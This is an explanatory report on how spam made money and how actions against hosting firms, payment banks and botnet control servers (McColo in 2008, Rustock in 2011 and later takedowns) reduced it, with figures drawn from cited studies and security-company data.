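# How action on banks, hosting companies and mail providers reduced spam, and whether the approach suits AI chips and cloud computing

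## How spam earns money, and what it means to act on a chokepoint

Spam is unsolicited email sent in bulk, usually to sell something or to defraud the recipient. It costs its recipients far more than it earns its senders. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that American firms and consumers bore costs of almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Those costs include time spent sorting through junk, real messages missed because a filter put them in the junk folder, and mail servers with more than five times the capacity that lawful email would need (listed from the paper in Hern, 2012, *The economics of spam*).

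Most defences against spam deal with one message at a time. A chokepoint intervention instead targets a resource that many offenders need and few suppliers provide. For spam, the candidates have been the companies that host spammers' machines, the banks that accept card payments for spammers' shops, and the large companies that run people's mailboxes. Governments and researchers have proposed similar action on AI chips and rented cloud computing, which also come from a small number of suppliers. Whether the approach worked against spam depended on how the spam business made money.

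### The three stages of the business

*Click Trajectories*, a 2011 study by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, followed spam from the email to the delivered parcel. It divided the business into advertising, click support and realization.

Advertising means getting the message in front of people. Blacklists of known spam senders had made it hard to send from a few fixed machines, so spammers turned to botnets, networks of infected computers ("bots") that one operator controls remotely through a control server. *The Underground Economy of Spam*, by Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, found that botnets sent most spam and that their operators often rented them out. One botnet, Cutwail, sent 87.7 billion emails in under four weeks of 2010, as Dark Reading reported from the botnet's own records.

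Click support covers everything between the recipient's click and the shop. The spammer needs a domain name, which a company called a registrar sells. A name server must translate that name into a numerical address, and a web server must hold the pages. Many spammers advertise a cheap throwaway domain that redirects to the real one, so that a blacklist catches only the throwaway. Some pay extra for "bulletproof" hosting from companies that ignore complaints.

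Realization is the stage that turns clicks into money. The customer pays by card, and the money moves from the bank that issued the card, across the Visa or Mastercard network, to the acquiring bank, which accepts card payments for the shop. The shop needs a merchant account at that bank to receive the money. A supplier then ships the goods.

One of the researchers' purchases shows how far apart these pieces can be. On 27 October 2010, a botnet called Grum delivered an email offering Viagra. Its link led to a domain registered nine days earlier through a Russian registrar. A machine in China provided the name service, and one in Brazil served the shop's website. The payment page came from an address in Turkey, and the money went to a bank in Baku, Azerbaijan. Ten days later the pills arrived from Chennai, India.

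Few spammers run all of this themselves. The shop in the example belonged to an affiliate program, a business that runs the online shop, payment and shipping, and pays spammers a commission on each sale. Levchenko and colleagues estimated the typical commission at 30–50%. *PharmaLeaks* (McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2012) gives more exact figures, drawn from the internal records of three pharmacy programs, GlavMed, SpamIt and RX-Promotion, which leaked during a feud between their owners. The records covered more than $185 million in sales. Commissions ranged from 15% to 45%, and most were between 30% and 40%.

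The split suits both sides. A spammer can concentrate on sending mail, and can switch to another program if one closes. The program pays only for advertising that produces sales, and it leaves the crime of infecting computers to others. It also keeps less of each sale than the spammer does. GlavMed and SpamIt took in $67.7 million in 2009, of which 36.8% went on commissions, 17.7% on goods and shipping, and about 10% on card processing. After overheads, programs of this kind kept about 10–20% of revenue as profit. The split also creates a possible chokepoint, because SpamIt arranged payment for 484 affiliates, so a few merchant accounts could carry the sales of hundreds of spammers.

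### Filtering, and the arithmetic of volume

Content filters check each message's text, links and other features, and block messages that look like spam. The security company Kaspersky, for example, combines analysis of the text and technical headers with signatures of known spam images, and its analysts add new signatures around the clock. When many users label a message as spam, the software can look for similar ones, and spammers then alter their messages to get past it. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) calls this a cat-and-mouse game, and adds that mail providers stop the overwhelming majority of spam before it reaches even the junk folder.

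Yet spam made money, and the best evidence of how comes from *Spamalytics*, a 2008 study by Chris Kanich and colleagues, who infiltrated a botnet called Storm. Storm passed its instructions through intermediate machines. The researchers ran several of these and rewrote the instructions so that links in the outgoing mail led to a copy of the spammers' pharmacy website that the researchers controlled. Visitors could fill a shopping cart there, but clicking "Checkout" produced an error page. The researchers counted each of these clicks as a sale, though they could not know whether every customer would have paid.

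Over 26 days the bots received orders to send 347,590,389 pharmacy messages. Recipients' mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million, or 23.8%. The messages produced 10,522 visits to the shop and 28 sales, worth $2,731.88 in total. In test accounts, about 7 in every 100,000 messages got past the filters to the inbox at Gmail, and none did at Hotmail.

A simple formula ties these quantities together:

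Profit = N(d·r·m − c) − F

N is the number of messages sent, and d is the share delivered, meaning accepted by recipients' mail servers. The number of purchases per delivered message is r, and m is the margin on each sale. Each message costs c to send, and F is fixed costs such as programmers' pay. A filter lowers d if it refuses mail at the server, and lowers r if it accepts the mail but puts it in a junk folder, with the same effect on profit.

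In the Storm figures, the share of messages delivered (d) was 0.238, and about one in 3 million delivered messages led to a purchase (r). The average order was worth $98, so a spammer on a 40% commission would have earned $39 per sale (m). Sending a million messages would therefore have earned roughly $3.

Rented delivery cost much more than that. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley calculated that a seller making $50 a sale needs 0.2 sales per 100,000 messages to break even when buying spam at retail, which implies a price of about $100 per million messages. Renting a botnet wholesale lowers the break-even rate to 0.06 and the implied price to about $30. Storm's campaign made 0.008 sales per 100,000 messages, far below either rate. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's operators were advertising for themselves, which would put c close to zero and most of the cost in F. They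 guessed that F was about the pay of two or three good programmers. For Cutwail, flyingpenguin's *The Underground Spam Economy* quotes an estimate by Stone-Gross and colleagues that the operators may have paid $1,500 to $15,000 on a recurring basis to maintain the supply of infected computers.

The table below uses round numbers close to Storm's for an operator of this kind: 20 billion messages a month, one purchase per 3 million delivered messages, and $40 a sale. The sending cost of 50 cents per million messages and the fixed costs of $20,000 a month are illustrative assumptions.

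| Situation | Messages sent | Share delivered | Margin per sale | Earned from sales | Sending cost | Profit after fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 billion | 25% | $40 | $66,700 | $10,000 | $36,700 |
| A filter halves delivery | 20 billion | 12.5% | $40 | $33,300 | $10,000 | $3,300 |
| The sender then doubles volume | 40 billion | 12.5% | $40 | $66,700 | $20,000 | $26,700 |
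| Payments stop clearing | 20 billion | 25% | $0 | $0 | $10,000 | −$30,000 |
| The sender then doubles volume | 40 billion | 25% | $0 | $0 | $20,000 | −$40,000 |

The sender can recover all the revenue lost to the filter by doubling the volume, which costs another $10,000 and leaves everyone's mail server handling twice as much spam. But when payments stop clearing, m is zero, and sending more messages only adds to the loss.

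The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of payment interventions. Spammers cannot always double N easily, because heavy sending gets bots blacklisted. Of the Storm bots that one large blacklist added only after they started spamming, half were added within an hour and a half. Spammers also cannot make up for better filtering indefinitely by sending more. If delivery in the example halves three times, a million messages earn 42 cents and cost 50 cents to send, so no volume makes a profit. Filtering can therefore end the business, but only by pushing earnings per message below the already tiny cost of sending one.

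Chokepoint interventions act on different parts of the formula. A botnet that loses its control servers cannot send, so N falls. If the domain or the web server disappears, the links in the spam stop working and r falls. Losing the acquiring bank removes m. The largest mailbox providers can lower d for many recipients at once. These effects last only until the spammer finds a substitute.

### Five tests for a chokepoint

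Levchenko and colleagues proposed weighing the effort an intervention takes against the damage it does to the spammer's business. The damage is the price of an equivalent resource plus the revenue the spammer loses while obtaining it. They also compared how many alternatives existed and who was in a position to act. Adding harm to lawful customers to these criteria gives five tests.

The *number of suppliers* matters because an offender cut off by one supplier moves to another when there are many to choose from. At the time of the study, about 900 accredited registrars sold domain names and thousands of companies sold hosting. But only two card networks, Visa and Mastercard, reached most Western customers, and three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

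*Replacement cost* is the money and effort an offender must spend to obtain an equivalent. Many domains cost less than $1 each in bulk. According to its accounts, RX-Promotion spent $114,000 on domains over seven months of 2010, only 1.5% of its revenue. Losing a bank can cost much more than losing a domain, because banks that serve risky merchants keep part of each merchant's revenue for months, as a holdback to cover refunds and fines. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) reports that a program that lost its bank could forfeit hundreds of thousands of dollars this way.

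*Replacement time* is how long the offender is out of business, or limited, until it replaces what it lost. The same study puts it at minutes for a domain and weeks for a banking relationship. For hosting, it has varied. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) records that spam recovered in less than a month after the hosting company 3FN went offline in 2009, and in two days after the loss of another, Real Host.

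Somebody must also have the *authority to act*, and a reason to use it. Visa and Mastercard have contracts with their member banks and can fine or expel them. Registrars can suspend a domain, but outsiders must persuade them one by one. Levchenko and colleagues described this as slow and "fraught with politics". A resource with very few suppliers can still be a poor target if nobody can compel or persuade them to act.

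The last test is the *harm to lawful users*. Shutting down a domain that serves only a fake pharmacy harms no honest customer, but blocking a large mail service would harm millions. Spammers exploit this. MIT's *The economics of spam*, a set of lecture notes, lists compromised webmail accounts among the ways around blacklists, since nobody can blacklist Yahoo, Gmail or Hotmail. A chokepoint with few suppliers often does worse on this test, because each supplier is likely to have a great many lawful customers.

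### How much email is spam

Security companies have measured spam's share of email for years, and their figures give a rough idea of how far the problem has receded. Dark Reading's *MessageLabs '09 Report* gives the 2008 and 2009 figures from MessageLabs, a service that belonged to the security company Symantec, and the SANS Internet Storm Center gives the MessageLabs figure for 2010. SC Cyberworld's *Spam in 2011 less is more dangerous* (2012) gives Kaspersky's figure for 2009, and Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* gives its latest.

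| Year | MessageLabs | Kaspersky |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 81.2% | – |
| 2009 | 87.7% | 85.2% |
| 2010 | 89.1% | 82.2% |
| 2011 | – | 80.26% |
| 2025 | – | 44.99% |

When spam's share of email fell from 85.2% to 44.99%, the number of spam messages for each legitimate one fell about sevenfold, from almost six to about 0.8. Spam is still close to half of all email, and Kaspersky's figure rose to 52.87% in November 2025.

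These counts deserve some caution. The two companies disagreed on whether spam's share rose or fell in 2010, probably because each saw different mail. Kaspersky drew its sample from clients, partners and "traps" it had set to catch spam. Its 2025 count also uses a broad definition of spam, which includes scams, phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords) and malicious software as well as unsolicited advertising.

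Spam's share of email can also change little when its volume changes a lot. If spam makes up 90% of email and half of it vanishes, the share falls only to 82%. Symantec's *Spam now accounts for 78.6 percent of all email traffic* (2011) reported that the volume of spam in January 2011 was 65.9% lower than a year earlier, while its share fell only from 83.9% to 78.6%. Both figures can be true of the same email only if lawful email also fell by more than half, which is hard to believe. More likely, they come from different samples. Estimates of volume are no more reliable. Campus Technology's *Spam and Botnets Litter E-Mail Usage* (2009) gives a MessageLabs estimate of 107 billion spam messages a day, and Scientific American's *Spam Hits Lowest Point Since 2008* gives a Symantec figure of 230 billion for July 2010.

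The long decline also can't be credited to any one measure. Spam's share of email would fall because of takedowns, payment bans, growth in lawful email, or spammers giving up as filters improved. The counts are more useful for judging single events, because a company can compare its own sensor data from the days before and after. Even then, only a large or lasting drop means much, since Kaspersky's daily figure varied between 70.1% and 90.8% during 2010.

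## The disconnection of the hosting company McColo in 2008

McColo was a small hosting company with servers in San Jose, California. In 2008 its customers included the operators of several of the largest spam botnets. On 11 November the two companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off, and the world's spam fell by more than half within hours. By late March 2009 spam was back to its old level.

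### How two network companies cut it off

Complaints about McColo had achieved little. Spamhaus, an organisation whose blacklists many mail servers use, recalls in its news item *Another one bytes the dust* that it and others had warned about the company for several years. Brian Krebs, a Washington Post reporter, then spent four months gathering evidence from security researchers. He sent it on 10 November to the providers that managed more than 90% of McColo's connection, according to his blog post, as copied to the mailing list of NANOG, a group of North American network operators. Hurricane Electric and Global Crossing both withdrew their service the next day. Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* (2008) gives the time as 1:30 p.m. in California.

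No court had ordered the disconnection. A federal official told Krebs (2008, *How Can So Much Spam Come From One Place?*) that the authorities had been investigating McColo but had struggled to build a case that would convince a jury. Benny Ng of Hurricane Electric said that his company had seen "no compelling overall picture" before Krebs's report. The company monitored blacklists for customers who sent spam, but those lists would not have flagged control servers, which do not send spam themselves. John Bambenek of the SANS Internet Storm Center doubted that the two providers had known so little.

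### Why the bots stopped sending

The disconnection cut off the infected computers in six major botnets from their control servers. It left the computers infected, but without instructions from the servers they had no spam to send.

*Studying Spamming Botnets Using Botlab*, a University of Washington study, explains the mechanism by describing what captured bots did when the researchers ran them under observation. Most of the bots sent the control server an ordinary web request for work. The server replied with a task, and after finishing it the bot reported back, for example on which email addresses were valid, and asked for more work.

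To make that request, a bot must know where the server is. The programs for two of the largest botnets, Srizbi and Rustock, contained the server's numerical internet address. McColo assigned these addresses to its customers, so a botnet's operator could not keep one after moving to another hosting company. If the program had contained a domain name instead, the operator could have pointed the name at a new server. Until then, the operators had little reason to worry about losing an address. Copies of Rustock in the laboratory had used the same one for 164 days without any downtime.

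A few botnets also sent most of the spam. Over 50 days in the spring of 2008, six of them sent 79% of the spam that reached the University of Washington, and Srizbi alone sent 35%. Stewart (2009), research director at the security company SecureWorks, recalled that the company had predicted that closing McColo would halve the world's spam.

### What one British provider saw

*How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examined the mail that a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers received from 6 October to 24 November 2008. Legitimate mail stayed fairly steady, at 1.1 to 1.6 million messages on most weekdays. Before the disconnection, spam varied hugely from day to day, which suggested a small number of very large senders. Spam dropped sharply after the disconnection and varied much less.

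The provider blocked spam in stages. It first rejected mail using checks that took little computing, such as whether the sender was on a blacklist, the recipient did not exist, or the sending program broke the technical rules for email. Only mail that passed these checks went to a content filter. Clayton wanted to know whether the spam that disappeared had been hard to block or, in the words of his conference slides, "easy to block", in which case its disappearance mattered little.

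Much of the spam that disappeared had been easy to filter. The provider checked for non-existent recipients for a few customers, and this check discarded up to 900,000 messages a day before the shutdown and about 50,000 a day afterwards, a fall of 94% from the peak. Mail from blacklisted senders also fell proportionately more than spam as a whole, although the provider used the blacklist check for only a few customers and changed its settings during the study. Blacklists became less useful just after the shutdown because the machines they listed had stopped sending.

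The figures for the whole provider are less clear-cut. Before the disconnection, the early checks stopped between 32% and 56% of spam, depending on the day. Afterwards they stopped about 43%, close to the middle of the earlier range. If total spam fell by 60%, the content filter's load fell by about half compared with a day at the top of that range, and by about two-thirds compared with a day at the bottom. Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009) reported that the reduction at the content filter was "a lot smaller" than at the early stages, but these percentages don't support so strong a claim. They do fit Clayton's narrower point that the large surges of spam before November were mostly mail the provider could reject with little processing.

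### Why estimates of the fall ranged from 5% to 90%

Spamhaus listed reports of the drop in spam ranging from 5% to 90%, and put its own figure at about 60%. Google's *2008* (2009), a review of the year in spam, gave 70%. IronPort, an email security firm, told Computerworld that spam had fallen by more than 40%, but *Host of Internet Spam Groups is Cut Off* (Krebs, 2008) quoted the firm as saying roughly 66%.

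Spamhaus attributed the low figures to the point at which people counted spam. Its 60% referred to attempted deliveries, including those that a blacklist refused. Many companies counted only the spam that got past the blacklists. Since blacklists already stopped most botnet spam, these companies could see little change when the botnets stopped sending.

The table shows the effect with invented numbers. It assumes a mail server whose blacklist stops 95% of botnet spam and no other spam.

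| Spam messages per minute | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent by botnets | 800 | 200 | 75% |
| Sent by others | 200 | 200 | 0% |
| All attempted deliveries | 1,000 | 400 | 60% |
| Left after the blacklist | 240 | 210 | 12.5% |

McColo's disconnection cut the spam arriving at mail servers by 60%, but cut the spam that got past the initial blocking by only 12.5%. Spamhaus considered a large drop in delivered spam a sign of weak defences, and advised anyone who had seen a drop of more than 30% to look into blocking spam on arrival. An executive at Cloudmark, which supplied the British provider's content filter, likewise told Krebs that people with very good filters probably had not benefited.

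High figures can also come from counting at only one point. Clayton's provider could have reported a fall of 94% if it had counted only mail to non-existent recipients. The figures also depended on the mix of senders, which varied from place to place. Mori, Esquivel and colleagues (2009) found in *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet* that Srizbi sent 11–15% of the spam reaching the University of Wisconsin in early 2008, but 30–45% of the spam reaching a company in Tokyo a few months later. They suspected the difference came from how spammers had collected the addresses.

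Attempted deliveries are the right measure of how much botnets were sending, N in the profit formula. But the drop in attempts overstates the damage to spammers' income, because much of the lost mail would never have reached anyone. SpamIt's leaked sales records, which cover the period, provide limited evidence of this. McCoy and colleagues describe its weekly orders as level from 2008 until a decline in mid-2009. They do not discuss McColo at that point, and such a broad description could miss a few bad weeks, but they would be unlikely to call orders level if SpamIt had lost most of them for months.

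### The return of the spam

McColo itself came back first, on Saturday 15 November, when it bought a connection through a reseller to the network of Telia, a European company with equipment in San Jose. Its servers had not moved and still had their old addresses, so bots could find them at once. Telia cancelled the connection after a few hours, according to Spamhaus, but Rustock's operators had already used it to redirect some of their bots to a server in Russia. Krebs reported an estimate by the security company FireEye that the operators could have regained control of 10,000 to 15,000 of about 100,000 infected machines.

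Srizbi's operators had prepared a fallback. If a bot could not reach its usual server, it generated a list of random-looking domain names and tried them in turn. The operators could run the same calculation, register one of the names and wait for the bots to connect. FireEye also worked out the calculation and bought names before the operators could. Keizer (2008), in *Massive botnet returns from the dead, starts spamming*, reports that the list changed every three days and that FireEye bought a couple of hundred names before deciding it could not afford to continue.

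The operators then registered the next five names and pointed them at servers in Estonia. On 25 November the bots began to reconnect and received a new version of their program and orders to send spam to Russian speakers, probably as a test. The Register's *Srizbi spam botnet in failed resurrection* (2008) reports that about 100,000 machines could reach the Estonian servers for some 13 hours before somebody in Estonia disconnected the servers. The new program again contained the servers' addresses, the same weakness that had cut off the bots two weeks earlier.

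Srizbi never regained its position. Mori and colleagues could recognise its bots by an unusual pattern in their network traffic. The older version vanished on the day of the shutdown, and only a newer one came back, in smaller numbers. From January to March 2009 Srizbi sent 2–8% of the Tokyo company's spam. Microsoft's tool for removing malicious software began to target Srizbi in February, which may have completed the decline that began with the shutdown.

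Yet spam recovered without Srizbi. Stewart explained that spammers who rented a botnet could easily switch to another, since most large botnets had a simple web page for customers. The shutdown had barely affected Cutwail, which sent more spam soon afterwards, and a minor botnet called Xarvester became one of the largest.

Estimates of how quickly spam recovered differed by source, as did estimates of how far it had fallen. The November figures below come from *Spam levels bounce back* (Martin, 2008), and the December figure comes from an expert quoted in Dark Reading's *Mega-D Botnet Returns After McColo Shutdown*. Symantec's figure is from *So Long McColo Lows, Oh Well* (Hines, 2009), and the University of Washington's is from the Botlab study. The late March figure is from Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009), and the last two rows are from Mori and colleagues.

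| Date | Measured at or by | Spam compared with its earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Late November 2008 | IronPort | Less than half |
| Late November 2008 | MessageLabs | About two-thirds |
| December 2008 | Expert quoted by Dark Reading | About 40% of September's |
| Early February 2009 | Symantec | Fully recovered |
| February 2009 | University of Washington | About 80% |
| Late March 2009 | Google | Fully recovered |
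| April 2009 | A research network site | Almost recovered |
| Early May 2009 | Company in Tokyo | Still lower, after more than four months at about half |

Google's date for when spam returned to its earlier level is the best single estimate, because its network covered more than 50,000 businesses. If spam fell by 65% and then rose steadily to that level over the 18 weeks to late March, the shutdown prevented about six weeks' worth of spam.

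In *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown*, DiBenedetto, Massey and colleagues (2009) studied the senders instead, using a security company's records of which internet addresses send spam. The number of spammers fell, and 87% of the regions that sent spam saw some reduction, but the count of addresses identified as spam sources kept rising and spam volume returned to its old level. Those results are hard to reconcile unless the rising count includes machines that had stopped sending spam. If it does, fewer senders were producing as much spam as before, which fits Stewart's account of customers crowding onto the surviving botnets.

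Botnet operators also changed their designs. *Botnets Tighten Defenses Year After McColo Shutdown* (Prince, 2009) reports that they replaced fixed numerical addresses with domain names, and that some sent commands through Twitter, Facebook and Google Groups. The 3FN shutdown stopped the Cutwail botnet for only two days before it returned at full strength with a new way to find its control servers. Google wrote that after such quick recoveries, the anti-spam community shifted its efforts from hosting companies to the botnets themselves.

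### McColo against the five tests

Botnet operators depended on McColo less than it appeared, because thousands of other companies sold hosting. The operators of six major botnets had chosen to keep their control servers at McColo. Many of those servers had come from Atrivo, another American hosting company, which had gone offline only weeks earlier.

The botnets' operators could replace a server cheaply. It was harder to reach bots that knew only the old address, or to infect new computers to replace them. Spammers who rented a botnet avoided this work because they could rent another. Replacement time also varied. Cutwail's customers lost almost no time, Rustock's operators needed weeks or months, and Srizbi's operators never recovered.

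The shutdown seems to have done little harm to lawful users, given that McColo was known for hosting botnets, fake pharmacies and images of child abuse. But Spamhaus assumed that the shutdown had set back any police investigations of those customers.

The McColo case only partly meets the test of authority. Hurricane Electric and Global Crossing could act within a day because they only had to stop serving a customer. But they could not prevent another network from selling McColo a connection, and they had no power over the servers, which stayed in the building with their data intact. Taking control of such machines required a court order, like the one used against Rustock in 2011.

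## The seizure of the Rustock botnet in 2011 and later takedowns

Rustock survived the McColo disconnection, and by the end of 2010 it was the world's largest source of spam. Symantec's *MessageLabs Intelligence identified that global spam volumes fell by 33.6%* (2011) put Rustock's output at about 44.1 billion messages a day, or 47.5% of all spam. On 16 March 2011 Microsoft and US marshals seized Rustock's control servers, and the botnet did not come back.

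### How Microsoft took the control servers

Microsoft had used the courts against a botnet once before, in February 2010, when a judge gave it the 276 domain names that the operators of Waledac, a smaller botnet, used to control their bots. Taking domain names would not have worked against Rustock, because its bots mainly used numerical (IP) addresses to find their control servers. To stop them, Microsoft needed to seize the servers at those addresses, which were housed at hosting companies.

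Krebs on Security (2011) explains how Richard Boscovich, a Microsoft lawyer, found the legal authority to seize Rustock's control servers. The Lanham Act, the American trademark law, lets a company seize counterfeit goods without notice and defend the seizure at a hearing several days later. Companies normally use it against fake handbags and pirated DVDs. Rustock's spam advertised fake Viagra and lotteries that misused Microsoft's name, and Boscovich argued that the control servers would hold the templates for those messages. Pfizer, which makes Viagra, supported the case with evidence of pills that its investigators had bought from the advertised shops. The judge agreed, and the hosting companies learned of the order only when the marshals arrived.

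Two marshals, two forensics experts and a Microsoft lawyer came to Wholesale Internet in Kansas City with a court order on the morning of 16 March, while others served similar orders elsewhere. Microsoft's *Taking Down Botnets* lists five hosting companies with servers in seven cities. Krebs on Security counts more than 100 control servers, and eWeek's *Spam Volumes Dip Slightly as Bagle Botnet Fills Rustock Shoes* (2011) counts 96. Only two of the servers were outside the United States, and the Dutch police helped to dismantle that part of the network.

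Microsoft had to disable all the servers at once, because any left running could have given the bots new addresses. It also had to stop the operators from putting a new machine at an old address, so the companies that carried the hosting firms' traffic blocked those addresses. Nobody had blocked McColo's addresses, so its servers worked again as soon as it found another connection.

The remaining danger was that Rustock's bots, like Srizbi's, had fallback domain names to try if they could not reach their usual servers. FireEye had stopped buying Srizbi's names in 2008 because of the cost. Joe Stewart of SecureWorks told Krebs on Security that Rustock's bots also seemed able to generate new names, possibly from the day's news headlines, which would have made the names impossible to calculate in advance.

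This time the court order gave Microsoft more than 1,500 domain names. Microsoft and its partners bought others that nobody had registered, and asked the companies that sell and manage domain names to block more, because buying them was becoming "very expensive". CN-CERT, China's computer emergency team, helped block registrations there. In September the court ordered tens of thousands of domain names and IP addresses disabled for two years, according to iTnews' *Microsoft passes Rustock evidence to FBI*.

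The seizure came at the start of one of Rustock's regular surges, which often made up 80% of all spam while they lasted. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels take a nose dive as Rustock apparently taken down* (2011) reports that Rustock's output dropped from a peak of over 250,000 emails a second to zero.

The operation had drawbacks for people other than spammers. Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor of computer crime, objected that a hard drive, unlike a fake handbag, may hold a great deal of information unrelated to the case. He wanted a separate legal remedy with privacy protections. Microsoft did not accuse the hosting companies of complicity, and Wholesale Internet's technology chief said he had never heard of Rustock. Spamhaus and the Shadowserver Foundation, which sends network operators reports of infected machines, replied that they had sent the company several warnings in the previous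 six months. The average Rustock control server had run for 251 days, so ordinary complaints had not worked.

### Cleaning the infected computers

After the seizure, the infected computers kept trying to contact their operators. Microsoft could direct these attempts to harmless servers, which recorded the addresses they came from. Microsoft passed the addresses to internet access providers and national computer emergency teams, which could contact the computers' owners.

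eWeek's *Rustock Botnet Size Nearly Halved Since Server Takedown* (2011) gives Microsoft's count of infected machines as more than 1.6 million at the end of March and just over 700,000 in June. By 13 September the number was 421,827, a fall of 74%, as Microsoft (2011) reported. India had the most infections and one of the steepest declines, from 322,566 to 46,865. In the United States the fall was 58%.

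These are counts of internet addresses, and one computer can appear under several addresses over time, so the trend is more reliable than the total. A blacklist operator had estimated at least 815,000 infected computers on the day of the seizure, about half of Microsoft's figure.

Some of the decline would have happened anyway, as people replaced old computers or reinstalled Windows. As a rough comparison, Microsoft saw 70,000 to 80,000 infected addresses when it took down the Waledac botnet and about 22,000 thirteen months later. At a steady rate, Waledac's number halved about every seven months, while Rustock's halved about every three. Microsoft added Rustock to its security updates, and many users ran removal tools. But the two botnets infected different computers, so the clean-up can't be credited with the whole difference.

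Cleaning matters because operators cannot quickly replace the infected computers they lose. An operator who recovers a fallback channel after a month regains most of the old botnet, whereas Rustock's operators would have regained about a quarter of theirs if they had done so after six months of cleaning.

Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of Rustock's operators, and gave its evidence to the FBI when it won the civil case. But Webroot, a security company, later wrote that the operators had never been brought to justice.

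### How much spam disappeared

Symantec's MessageLabs service estimated that spam fell by about 37%, from 52 billion messages a day in the week before the seizure to about 33 billion in the days after it. The *Internet Threats Trend Report* (2011) from Commtouch, another security company, gives much higher volumes but a fairly similar decline of 29%, from an average of 168 billion messages a day in March before the seizure to 119 billion in the last two weeks of the month.

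Some reports at the time made the effect look much smaller. eWeek wrote that spam volume for all of March had fallen by only about 2% because other botnets had filled the gap, but Symantec's 2% figure referred to spam's share of email, not its volume. Securelist's *Spam report* (2011) shows a slight rise in Kaspersky's measure of that share in March, to 79.6%.

Other botnets competed for Rustock's customers. Bagle became the most active, sending about 8.3 billion messages a day, but it had been growing since the end of 2010, so it replaced little of the spam that disappeared in March. There were also signs of an effort to rebuild. About two weeks after the seizure, emails with malicious attachments briefly made up more than 30% of all email that Commtouch saw, and the number of newly active bots more than doubled.

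Yet spam volume stayed down until early 2013. Commtouch's *Industry and Government Efforts Cause Sustained Drop in Spam Levels* (2012) reports a fall from about 150 billion messages a day before the seizure to 94 billion in the first quarter of 2012. Commtouch (2013) later reported that spam had doubled between December 2012 and March 2013, but March's average of 117.8 billion messages a day was still no higher than the level just after the seizure two years earlier.

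### Why Rustock alone does not explain the decline

Spam had been falling for months before the marshals arrived. Terry Zink, a program manager who wrote about spam, dated the peak to May 2010 in CircleID's *Spam Levels Still Lower a Year After Rustock* (2012). The table compares the two security companies' estimates, in billions of messages a day. Commtouch's quarterly averages for 2010 come from Cyren, as Commtouch was later called. Symantec's figure for the end of 2010 follows from its estimate that Rustock's 44.1 billion messages made up 47.5% of all spam.

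| Period | Symantec | Commtouch |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2010 | 230 (July only) | 198 |
| October to December 2010 | 93 (end of year) | 142 |
| March 2011, before the seizure | 52 | 168 |
| March 2011, after the seizure | 33 | 119 |
| January to March 2012 | – | 94 |
| January to March 2013 | – | 97 |

Between the summer of 2010 and the end of March 2011, Symantec's estimate of spam fell by 197 billion messages a day. About a tenth of that drop, 19 billion, came in the week of the seizure. In Commtouch's figures, the seizure accounts for 49 billion of a 79 billion drop, or about 60%. The two series differ widely for the winter, and Symantec may have used a different method for its July figure than for its later ones. But in both series, a substantial part of the decline came before the seizure.

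Rustock itself was part of that earlier decline. Symantec put its output at 13.8 billion messages a day in March, less than a third of the level at the end of 2010, and it had stopped almost completely over Christmas. An analyst quoted by Silicon UK had also noticed the decline in the months before the seizure. The seizure therefore removed a botnet that was already sending much less than at its peak.

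One likely reason is the closure of SpamIt, the pharmacy affiliate program whose leaked records appear earlier. SpamIt shut at the end of September 2010, shortly before the Russian police announced a criminal case against the man they suspected of running it. When a program closes, its spammers still have working botnets but nothing to sell until another program accepts them. Commtouch's average daily count fell from 198 billion messages in the third quarter to 162 billion in October, before the Christmas lull. The share of spam that advertised pharmacies dropped from 42% in the last quarter of 2010 to 28% in the first quarter of 2011. Both drops fit the timing of SpamIt's closure well, but spam had been declining since May, so they don't show how much the closure contributed.

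Commtouch's technology chief thought that further botnet takedowns, and more prosecutions of spammers and of sellers of fake medicines and luxury goods, then kept spam from returning. A rival explanation is the pressure, starting in 2011, on the banks that processed spammers' payments. Zink thought that spammers had also changed their methods, with some sending smaller, more targeted campaigns that attracted less attention and others moving to fake accounts on Facebook, Twitter and Pinterest. If so, part of the drop in email spam came from spammers moving to other channels.

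### Takedowns that lasted, and takedowns that did not

Later operations against botnets used many of the same methods with very different results. The table compares six of them.

| Botnet | Takedown | Arrests | Fallback channels | Infected computers | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waledac | February 2010 | None | Blocked | About 70% gone in 13 months | A successor, Kelihos, appeared within the year |
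| Rustock | March 2011 | None | Blocked | 74% gone in six months | Did not return |
| Kelihos | 2011 and later | Suspected operator in 2017 | Peer-to-peer network and backup domains | Authorities notified owners in 2017 | Rebuilt repeatedly until 2017 |
| Grum | July 2012 | None | None built in | Left infected | Never regained its former size |
| Necurs | March 2020 | None | Millions of domains blocked in advance | Partly cleaned through access providers | Did not return as a large spam sender |
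| Emotet | January 2021 | Two in Ukraine | Blocked | Police uninstalled the malware | Returned in November 2021 |

The takedown of Waledac ended the botnet but not the business behind it. Waledac had sent about 1.5 billion messages a day, a small share of the world's spam, and its bots never worked again. But CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* describes Kelihos as Waledac's successor, and says that Kelihos came back in a more robust form after each of several takedowns. Kelihos bots passed instructions to one another, which made central servers less important, and they could also use backup domains.

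In September 2011 Microsoft acted against the Kelihos botnet under an order that the court kept secret for four days, until Microsoft's lawyers served it. Microsoft also named a defendant for the first time, the owner of a company that provided domain names, eWeek reported. The botnet was rebuilt, but a combination of measures ended it in 2017. Spanish police arrested the suspected operator while the US Department of Justice took control of the network. The department's court filing also set out a plan to notify victims and explain how to remove the malware.

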